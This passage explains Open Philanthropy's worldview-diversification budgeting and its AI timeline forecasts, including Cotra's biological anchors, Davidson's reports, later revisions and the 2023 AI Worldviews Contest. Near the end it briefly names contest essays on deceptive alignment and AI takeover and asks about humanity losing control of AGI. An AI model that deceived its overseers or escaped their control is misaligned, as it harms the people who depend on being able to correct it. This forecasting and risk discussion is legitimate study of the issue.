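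Her difficulty was the prior, meaning what the imagined parties expect before they see the facts. No one can say whether the number of animals on factory farms is surprisingly large without first deciding how many to expect. Cotra considered several starting points:

- **The beginning of organised philanthropy, around the 1800s.** People focused on global poverty might have chosen to have more of their money in the 1910s, 1950s or 1960s, when poverty was worse and donors could already help. Long-termists and animal advocates might have chosen roughly the present.
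- **The beginning of the universe.** Long-termists would trade away nearly all their influence in smaller universes for more in the largest possible one. Since ours could have been larger, they would have to give up most of their money here.
- **About 2010, when the staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were entering the field.** Whatever they were surprised to learn afterwards, such as how cheaply they could help chickens, would earn its worldview more money.

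Cotra liked the 2010 version best, although her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that it seemed arbitrary to favor those particular people's expectations. She also proposed that the parties agree now to give long-termists more if AI risk later proves larger or easier to reduce than they currently think. Because she did not fully trust any of the starting points, she suggested that fairness agreements govern only "maybe like a quarter of the money", and that the version that goes back to the beginning of time govern only part of that quarter.

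How much extra money long-termists get because of AI depends heavily on which forecast the parties start from. Open Philanthropy's early investigation had said only that human-level AI might plausibly arrive this century. Compared with that, a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 might count as a surprise that earns long-termists more money. If the parties start from the 2016 forecast, they already expect that much, and only later changes count. Because fairness agreements give money for changes in belief, someone who had short timelines all along would get less than someone who was wrong at first and then changed their mind, however alarmed the first person had been.

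By 2021, according to Cotra, Open Philanthropy was moving towards perhaps 10 or 20 buckets, with staff arguing over each one's estimated value and over less tangible matters such as the quality of feedback and the risk of self-delusion. Staff could then consider a new forecast when setting a bucket's budget, without first working out what imaginary negotiators would have agreed.

### One change of mind under different rules

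Suppose a foundation funds work on AI, pandemics and global health, and gives them weights of 10, 10 and 20. If it spends in proportion to these weights, AI gets 25 per cent of the money, pandemics 25 and health 50. This is the best policy if every doubling of a cause's budget adds a fixed amount of good proportional to the cause's weight. The good done by one more dollar is then proportional to the weight divided by the money already spent on that cause.

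New evidence then suggests that transformative AI is much nearer, and the foundation raises AI's weight from 10 to 50. Nothing else changes.

| Rule | AI | Pandemics | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| One common estimate | 62.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Fixed long-term and health buckets | 41.7 | 8.3 | 50 |
| The same buckets with a fairness agreement | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Timeline camps within the long-term half | 36.1 | 13.9 | 50 |

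With one common estimate, the weights now add up to 80, of which AI has 50, and health loses half its money. With fixed buckets, AI and pandemics still share the long-term half of the budget, now in the ratio 5 to 1, and health's share doesn't change. If a fairness agreement moves ten percentage points to the long-term bucket, that bucket grows to 60 percent of the budget, and AI and pandemics divide it in the same ratio.

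In the last row, AI timelines are treated almost like worldviews. Suppose two camps control the long-term half of the budget. The short-timelines camp spends only on AI, while the long-timelines camp divides its money between AI and pandemics in the ratio 4 to 5. At first the short-timelines camp controls 10 per cent of the long-term half, or 5 points of the whole budget. The long-timelines camp controls the other 45 points and spends 20 on AI and 25 on pandemics. AI and pandemics therefore get 25 points each, as in the starting position.

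After the news, the short camp's share of the long-term money rises to 50 per cent, or 25 points. The long camp puts 11.1 of its 25 points into AI and 13.9 into pandemics. AI's total is 36.1, the smallest increase in the table, because the long camp still divides its half of the long-term money as before. If the short camp's share were fixed at 10 per cent regardless of opinion, the figures would stay at 25, 25 and 50.

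AI's share rises under all four rules in the table, so an outsider who sees only that AI grants have grown learns little about which rule the foundation uses. The health share is more informative because it falls only under a common estimate or a fairness agreement. To tell camps from ordinary fixed buckets, the outsider has to look at how the long-term half is divided. AI gets five times as much as pandemics in one case and 2.6 times as much in the other.

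### Different prices for the same good

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, objected that separate budgets make a funder value the same things inconsistently. He considered a foundation that gives a fixed sum each year to each of two causes, one producing "greens" and the other "reds". The grants it makes and refuses imply a range for the relative value of greens and reds. If it passes up 2 reds to get 10 greens, and elsewhere passes up 5 greens to get 3 reds, it must value a green at between 0.2 and 0.6 of a red. If the next year brings better red projects and worse green ones but the budgets stay the same, the foundation's choices can imply a range that doesn't overlap with the earlier one.

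Suppose, for illustration, that one more dollar buys 4 greens or 1 red this year, and 1 green or 4 reds next year. Moving a dollar from red to green this year and another from green to red next year produces 3 extra greens and 3 extra reds. Both causes gain, and neither gets less money over the two years. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, and Sempere thought that missing such improvements was a powerful argument against fixed budgets.

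He wanted funders to estimate the relative value of different causes and divide their money so that the last dollar given to each achieved the same amount. He conceded that such estimates were very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work, but thought that better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum compared with a fortune of tens of billions.

In a comment on Sempere's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the same waste can occur within a single worldview if it has to spend the same amount every year. Letting each worldview save money or borrow from its own future budget solves much of the problem. The 2018 rules already allowed for this in part, because they divided capital instead of yearly spending and let Open Philanthropy compare a grant now with a grant later by each bucket's own standard. Open Philanthropy's preference for stable budgets would still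 have left some gains unused, but Karthik Tadepalli gave a reason for stability in the same discussion: few animal charities could survive if their funding went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million from one year to the next.

Trade between worldviews would recover more of the loss, but Ngo saw a danger in it, which he illustrated with AI. People worried about AI might become more alarmed every year, and each year borrow from the money for farm animals, promising to repay it when they calm down. These loans would defeat the purpose of a separate animal bucket, which was to protect that work in case the AI worldview was totally wrong. The lenders can't assume that the borrowers are as likely to become less alarmed as more. Ngo suggested that the borrowers could make concrete predictions about what would raise or lower their alarm, but he admitted this would take a lot of new intellectual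 work.

Sempere answered that as the danger from AI grows, a funder with fixed buckets gives up more and more reduction in that danger for each extra unit of animal welfare. The invented foundation has the same problem. Before the news, an extra dollar does equal good in every area. With fixed buckets afterwards, the weight divided by spending is 1.2 for AI (50 ÷ 41.7) and 0.4 for health (20 ÷ 50), so the last dollar for AI does three times as much good as the last one for health. The fairness agreement reduces that ratio to two, and only the common estimate removes the gap.

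The best reply is that these ratios assume a common scale for AI work and health work. Michael St. Jules, another commenter, argued that Sempere's solution assumed away one of the main problems of moral uncertainty, that different moral theories share no uncontroversial unit. Without one, "three times as much good" has no agreed meaning, and a funder can't correct its prices until it decides which theory's unit to use. Sempere noted that Open Philanthropy had a single main funder, who could reflect on what he valued and settle on a scale. Ngo replied that one person may hold several worldviews, and that dividing the money resembled what he himself would do if asked to compare them.

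This reply defends separate buckets for people who disagree about values, but it does not answer the objection from Pareto improvements, which produce more of both goods and so need no common scale. The organisation was also not fully committed to the reply. Oehlsen, who then led its global health and wellbeing grantmaking, wrote in 2023 that human and animal work each had a separate standard, and that staff were unsure whether they should try to equalise returns between them. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a later restatement of the policy, accepts that dividing money this way will not maximise impact by any single standard.

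The reply is much weaker for AI timelines. In the invented foundation, the two camps agree on the goal and disagree about a date. After the news, by the foundation's weights, the last dollar for AI does nearly twice as much good as the last dollar for pandemics (50 ÷ 36.1 against 10 ÷ 13.9). Moral uncertainty can't justify that gap, because both causes serve the same goal. A funder might still accept the gap as insurance against a badly mistaken forecast, or to keep a sceptical team in place in case opinion shifts back.

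Camps like these could also make an unusually good trade. People with short timelines expect money in twenty years to come too late, so they should gladly give up a large sum then for a smaller one now. People with long timelines should accept if they end up with more in total. A fixed repayment date would deal with Ngo's worry, since the borrowers could not delay repayment because they were still alarmed. St. Jules favoured a general scheme of this sort, in which representatives of different moral theories hold money in proportion to the credence in each theory and may lend it according to urgency.

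Neither the 2016 essay nor the 2018 update proposed buckets for different views on AI timelines. Cotra recalled that in 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was considering which worldviews and causes should receive most of its planned growth, and the date of transformative AI seemed the most urgent factual question that could affect the budget. The organisation had been relying on Karnofsky's conversations with his advisers, and she set out to produce an estimate that depended less on trusting them.

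## The reports on when transformative AI might arrive

Cotra's estimate was part of a research programme that Open Philanthropy started in 2019, which Karnofsky called "worldview investigations" in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Staff would pick debatable views that strongly affected the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides, and write them up in enough detail for outsiders to find any mistakes. His example was the forecast that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036, which is narrower than a worldview in the sense of a whole approach to charity.

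Open Philanthropy was waiting for the answers before making some budget decisions. In 2018 it had been considering whether to expand its near-termist causes, which could absorb more money, or save for long-termist work, which was less ready for it. It chose to hold more in reserve until it was surer of its priorities, and Karnofsky expected to avoid major growth in total giving for the time being. Nick Beckstead led the new programme, which aimed to produce fairly thorough accounts of one or two key beliefs by 2020.

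Cotra at first planned a simple evaluation of the technical advisers' arguments. Complications kept coming up, and the work lasted from about May 2019 to July 2020.

### How the biological-anchors estimate works

Cotra posted a draft of her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, in September 2020. Its main assumption is that someone will be able to build transformative AI once they can afford enough computation to train it. She therefore estimated how much computation the training would take, how much the biggest spender could buy each year, and when that would be enough.

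In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she used a demanding version of the definition, in which the software would have to make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. The most important was the human brain. In a 2020 companion report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, her colleague Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per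 cent. Cotra assumed that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's, and used 10¹⁶ operations a second as her middle estimate.

That is only the cost of running the model. To train it, engineers run it on a huge number of examples and adjust it as they go, so the total also depends on how many examples there are and how long each one lasts. Cotra worked out the number from the size of the model, and her median was about 22 trillion. She called the length of an example its horizon, meaning how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word in a text has a horizon of about one second, measured by how long a person would take. Learning to run a research project might have a horizon of months. If the horizon averages 32 seconds, training takes

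10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁰

operations. This is close to the median of 10³¹ that Cotra gave for short horizons, and some 30 million times what GPT-3 needed.

She did not know which horizon was right, or whether the brain was the right comparison, so she divided her credence among six anchors.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Years for the need to halve |
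|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of seconds to minutes | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 |
| Genome | Model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of minutes to days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of weeks to years | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 |
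| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 |

The weights add up to 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for the chance that none of these amounts would be enough. The last column is her forecast of algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that achieve the same result with less computation. She also capped this progress for each anchor, from about a hundredfold for the smallest to a hundred-thousandfold for the largest.

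For hardware, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that the number would double every two and a half years. For spending, she assumed that someone would be willing to put $1 billion into a single training run by 2025, and that this sum would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest national economy. A simplified calculation for the short-horizon anchor goes like this:

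| Year | Operations per dollar | Largest budget | Operations affordable | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2036 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | $45 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |

The amount of computation that is affordable overtakes the amount needed in about 2036. Since 10³¹ was the middle of a wide range, the short-horizon anchor gives roughly even odds of transformative AI by then, so it contributes half of its 20 per cent weight, or 10 points. By the same method, the lifetime anchor becomes affordable in about 2028 and adds most of its 5 points. The other anchors add a little. The total probability by 2036 is around 15 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in Cotra's full model.

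In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the bottom line of the exercise as about a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50 per cent chance by about 2050. These figures were close to her own overall view in 2020, though she said her answers would have varied quite a lot from one day to the next.

The estimate for 2036 depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. Someone who moved 20 points from the long and medium horizons to the short one would add about 10 points to the probability by 2036 without disputing any facts about chips or brains. Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, wrote that people can disagree about timelines because one of them knows more facts, because one has built a better model, or because their intuitions differ about how much weight to give each consideration. In her experience,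 most large and lasting disagreements came from differing intuitions, which were the hardest to change.

This made the report more useful for identifying disagreements than for resolving them. Two colleagues could use it to find out that they differed over the length of the training horizon, but Open Philanthropy still had to decide whose intuition to use.

### Forecasts that left out the details of AI

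Many people find any forecast of transformative AI this century too wild to take seriously. Three companion reports tested that reaction by examining what someone should expect before looking at how AI works.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors." Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, described the idea as a version of the sunrise problem, in which you estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow knowing only that it has risen every day so far. There are simple rules for making this estimate, and Davidson adapted them to estimate the chance that someone will build an AI that matches people in all areas, given that every past year has ended without one.

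Under the oldest such rule, Laplace's, the chance of a success within the next *m* attempts after *n* failures is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Counting each year since 1956 as one attempt gives 65 failures by 2021, so the chance of success by 2036 is 15 ÷ 81, or about 19 per cent. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in the first year, which is far too high. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which lowers the chance of success by 2036 to 4 per cent.

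Counting years also ignores growth in the number of researchers and the amount of computing, which has been so great that the next few decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. Allowing for that growth raises the estimate again. Davidson's best guess was 8 per cent by 2036 (with a range from 1 to 18 per cent), 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100.

The other two reports dealt with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and AI would have to raise that to 20 to 30 per cent to meet Cotra's definition of transformative. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) used a much longer record, in which growth has mostly sped up. One explanation is a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Roodman's projection of this long trend implied explosive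 growth sometime between 2043 and 2065.

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) compared the long acceleration of economic growth with its steadiness over the last 200 years. He defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible by 2100. Karnofsky did not treat Roodman's dates as a main forecast and accepted that there were good reasons to give them limited weight. He valued the growth reports because they weakened the objection that the world never changes that fast.

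### Karnofsky's summary in 2021

That year Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive, gave his own probabilities for AI that could automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a post on his personal blog, brought the reports together. The main numbers were:

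| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| A survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky used the reports for different purposes rather than averaging them. He used Davidson's priors and the growth reports to decide how strong the evidence for transformative AI needed to be. Since Davidson's figures were lower than his own, but not enormously lower, he concluded that the evidence did not have to be overwhelming. He then relied mainly on Cotra's anchors and the survey for his best guess. He acknowledged that no expert consensus supported or contradicted him, and that most of the reports came from his own organisation.

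After hundreds of pages of research, Holden Karnofsky's estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was still "at least 10 per cent", as it had been in 2016. But he now also had a median date and a probability for the whole century. Outsiders could also check most of the reasoning, instead of having to trust his friends' judgment as they had in 2016.

### Shorter timelines in 2022

Cotra shortened her timeline within two years. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on an effective altruism forum, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra now gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050.

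Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research work would be enough. For example, if people would need ten years to get from there to an AI scientist, and automated researchers made the field ten times as fast, it would take one year.

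This also made short horizons more plausible. She had given weight to long ones because she thought a transformative model would have to be good at learning unfamiliar skills, which might take very long training examples. AI research seemed less likely to require that, because there is plenty of code to learn from and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that simply scaling up language models, with horizons of about one second, would be enough.

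She had also found that her starting figure for hardware was nearly ten times too low, partly because companies were getting more computation per dollar in 2020 than she had assumed. In the worked example, correcting the figure brings the date forward by about two and a half years, and shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to one second brings it forward by another four years.

Other changes were smaller. Deep learning had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, though it could have, and some test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. Two developments suggested a later arrival. New research suggested that training large models took more data than she had assumed, and companies had found fewer profitable uses for language models than she would have guessed.

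Readers commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* questioned the shape of the new forecast. One noted that the probability rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only 1 point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that this was not necessarily a mistake, because spending on AI was growing too fast to continue for long, and progress would slow if the boom ended without transformative AI. The reader accepted that growth would slow at some point, but answered that uncertainty about when should make the curve smoother.

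Cotra had also started to account for how early AI could help fund and carry out the research that leads to later AI. Davidson developed this idea into the last big report of the series, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in January 2023. He defined "takeoff" as the period between AI that could do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. His median estimate for its length was about three years. Including early AI's contribution to later research moved the median date in Cotra's framework from 2053 to 2043.

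The model behind the report had existed for at least a year by then. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who had helped build it said that the basic version was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the following year adding features and answering feedback. Another commenter said that the programme's reports usually took more than a year, including a slow final stage of expert review. That schedule was poorly suited to a forecast whose author had changed her median by ten years within two years.

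### What the reports changed in the budget

Open Philanthropy wanted the forecasts to influence its spending. In early 2021, Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, asked whether it would matter if everyone moved their median from 2050 to 2032. Cotra answered that it would "make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". Staff were looking for evidence that could convince them that timelines were significantly shorter than hers. Cotra was also working at the time on how much risk the last long-termist dollar could reduce.

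When Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040, it had little effect on spending. She wrote that in theory the change should favour AI risk over other areas, such as engineered pandemics. In practice, Open Philanthropy would already have liked to spend more on AI under her old timelines, but it had too few people to find and assess grants. She expected the biggest effect to be that she and others would be more forceful and less sheepish about urgency when trying to recruit people.

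This is the best published evidence on the question, and it comes from the person who made the forecast. A higher probability of transformative AI raises the value of an AI grant, but it doesn't lead to more spending if nobody has time to investigate the grant. So a flat AI budget after 2022 would not show that staff ignored the forecast.

No known public document shows that Open Philanthropy raised or cut a budget, or made a particular grant, because of one of these reports. The closest case is its 2018 decision to hold money in reserve, but that came before the reports, and the stated reason was uncertainty about causes in general.

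People who dealt with the organisation disagree about whether Cotra's report represented its view. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky said staff had told him in person that it did, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly such premises. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected transformative AI sooner than the report forecast. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, had seen the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public, and he didn't think the organisation was backing their conclusions.

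In the other copy of the discussion, one person who replied to Yudkowsky believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years. Many staff thought that a grant could achieve more if transformative AI came soon, so they concentrated on that case even if they did not consider it the most likely. That would explain how a funder with a median of 2050 could still make grants aimed at 2035. But the claim is one person's impression, with no grant figures to support it.

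Cotra later moved from forecasting to grantmaking. According to 80,000 Hours, she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024. Her views on timing probably affected those grants, but this is a guess based on her job, and the reports may not have influenced the grants at all.

### Arguments over the method

Yudkowsky thought the anchors were useless. He believed the amount of computation in a brain is a very poor guide to how much a machine needs, because engineers and evolution work so differently. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant.

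Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI might come. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that it could well come this century, which was the main point sceptics outside the field disputed. It is a weaker defence of a median of 2050, which matters because dividing money between slow and fast projects requires something closer to a median.

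Unlike Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo considered the report by far the best work on the subject and thought everyone should use its framework, but with different numbers. When he replaced each number in the spreadsheet with his own estimate, he got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, and that he had never denied their influence.

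Yudkowsky's objection is right about the weights, for which Cotra had little evidence. It is less convincing for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, which people could later measure, and those measurements have settled part of the argument.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model was mostly a restatement of one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, almost any requirement eventually becomes affordable. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on this part. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later criticised the model as overconfident because it used fixed values for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

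The influence of social pressure is harder to test. Yudkowsky suspected Open Philanthropy of arriving at beliefs that pleased its funders and friends. Cotra had described pressures on herself in both directions. A big revision would make her earlier views look unreasonable, so she had a motive to change her mind slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that hers were too long and hardly any that they were too short. Nearly everyone outside that circle would have said they were too short, and she admitted to being less curious about those objections than she should have been.

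### How the forecasts have fared

By early 2026 the median of 2050 looked about twenty years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February, Scott Alexander thought Cotra had been right about most of the difficult questions. In his view, progress had come mainly from more computation and steady improvements in using it, and no change of approach had been large enough to vindicate Yudkowsky's prediction. The brain-sized anchors also seemed roughly correct to him.

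The forecasts' big error was in algorithmic progress. Alexander used a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared the forecasts with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected training methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the methods became three times as efficient each year. Computation also grew faster than forecast. As a result, effective computation, the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of its use, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while the forecasts implied 3.6. After five years at those rates, the true figure would be about 230 times the forecast.

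Cotra's main source found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for something nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improved much faster at the frontier of AI than on easy tasks like that one. In a 2022 comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader had asked whether she still used such a slow rate when newer data suggested that efficiency doubled every year.

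If the computation required in the short-horizon example falls threefold every year without limit, the crossing point moves from 2036 to late 2027. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Her spending forecast was far more accurate. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* pointed out that in 2020 she had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range questions, predicted in 2022 that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. So Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI too late, but it predicted spending on it much better than some respected forecasters did.

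In the same debate, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI and economic growth, argued that nobody had yet disproved the 2020 forecast. Cotra's definition requires software that can raise world growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year, and in December 2025 his own median estimate for that was still around 2045. He is right that the strict definition matters, because many of the people who now say 2030 are forecasting something less demanding. But the date when AI becomes dangerous may be more useful to a funder trying to prevent a disaster, and it could come well before AI transforms the economy.

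Cotra's later statements also use a different milestone. In an interview recorded in 2025, she told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI would probably be better than the best human experts at any task they can do remotely. She thought such systems might then need only a year or two to start running the factories and supply chains that make more of them. She was still more cautious than many people in the industry. At a conference in late 2024, a moderator asked a panel of about ten who expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Seven or eight panellists raised their hands, but Cotra did not.

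Even that may have been too cautious. By early 2026 Cotra was working at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and had published new predictions for the year. One month later she said she had underestimated how fast AI software engineers would improve, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* (2026).

Kokotajlo's dates have also moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire human software staff. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly further.

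Forethought's fundraising appeal, *Donate*, notes that Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team no longer exists. Carlsmith has moved to Anthropic, and Davidson is at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to very powerful AI. Kokotajlo calls Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to the old team and to Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

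## The 2023 contest for arguments about AI forecasts

In November 2022, while Davidson was finishing the last of the big reports, Open Philanthropy said it would pay outsiders to challenge its views on AI. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) explained that the organisation wanted to keep testing its arguments because the timing and consequences of advanced AI were so uncertain.

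Open Philanthropy modelled its contest on one run by the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, the fund had offered $1.5 million for arguments that moved its probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. The fund collapsed along with FTX in November 2022. Open Philanthropy hoped that its much smaller prizes would encourage people who had already started entries to publish them.

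### Rules and judges

Entrants had from 10 March to 31 May 2023 to answer one of two questions:

- What is the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043?
- If someone develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability that humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe?

Open Philanthropy (2023) used "AGI" to mean something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. It explained in a footnote that its real interest was the danger from advanced AI, so it also welcomed essays about related ideas such as transformative AI.

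A panel of employees awarded the prizes. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs about the date or the danger, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts behind them. Judges could credit an essay that changed the shape of their probability curve without moving their central estimate.

The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to about 45 per cent. This is the most direct published evidence of how far the foundation's staff disagreed about timing. The panel included people from both the global health and the long-termist teams, but Open Philanthropy kept their names secret and did not break the figures down by team, so the range can't show whether the health staff expected AGI later than the long-termist staff.

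A gap that wide is enough to change which grant a judge would choose. If the chance of AGI is the same in every year up to 2043, then 10 per cent by 2043 implies about 5 per cent within ten years, and 45 per cent implies about 26. In the earlier hypothetical choice between malaria nets and an AI grant, the two options tied at about 8 per cent, so a judge at the bottom of the range would buy nets and a judge at the top would fund the AI group.

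The judges disagreed even more about danger. Their probabilities of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ran from about 5 to about 50 per cent.

Even the highest figure for 2043 was lower than Cotra's 2022 estimate of 50 per cent by 2040. Yet Open Philanthropy said that its published work, including hers, broadly represented the panel's views. The most likely explanation is that the contest used a more demanding definition than she did.

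### Winners

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners:

| Prize | Entry | Entrants |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | *AGI and the EMH* | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow |
| $50,000 | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Quintin Pope |
| $37,500 | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | David Wheaton |
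| $37,500 | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Zach Freitas-Groff |
| $25,000 | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Michael Cohen |
| $25,000 | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | Alex Bates |

Only the first of the six is about timing. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on the 2043 question, was surprised that the other five were about risk and said this was disappointing for everyone who had written about dates.

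The foundation gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to "our AI worldview". The superforecasters' low estimates of training costs came from that tournament.

### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) did not win, but it took the most sceptical position on timing and drew a detailed rebuttal. It applied the contest's demanding definition of AGI, which excluded both expensive superhuman AI and cheap AI that was good at some jobs but poor at others. It listed ten things that would have to go right and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

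| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
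| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 per cent, even though few of them look extreme and their geometric mean is about 58 per cent. To reach the lowest judge's 10 per cent, the steps would need to average about 79 per cent, and to reach 45 per cent they would need to average 92 per cent. The five derailments matter much less than the first five steps, since removing the derailments would raise the answer to only 1.1 per cent.

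This method can go wrong when the steps are correlated. If five steps each have a 50 per cent chance and are independent, the chance of all five is 3 per cent. But suppose there are even odds that AI starts to speed up research, and that each step is 90 per cent likely if it does and 10 per cent likely if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this, and in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* they answered that their figures already took the earlier successes into account. That is the right way to multiply, but it is hard to do by intuition, because in the example the second step should rise from 50 to 82 per cent once the first has happened, and the third to 89 per cent once the first two have.

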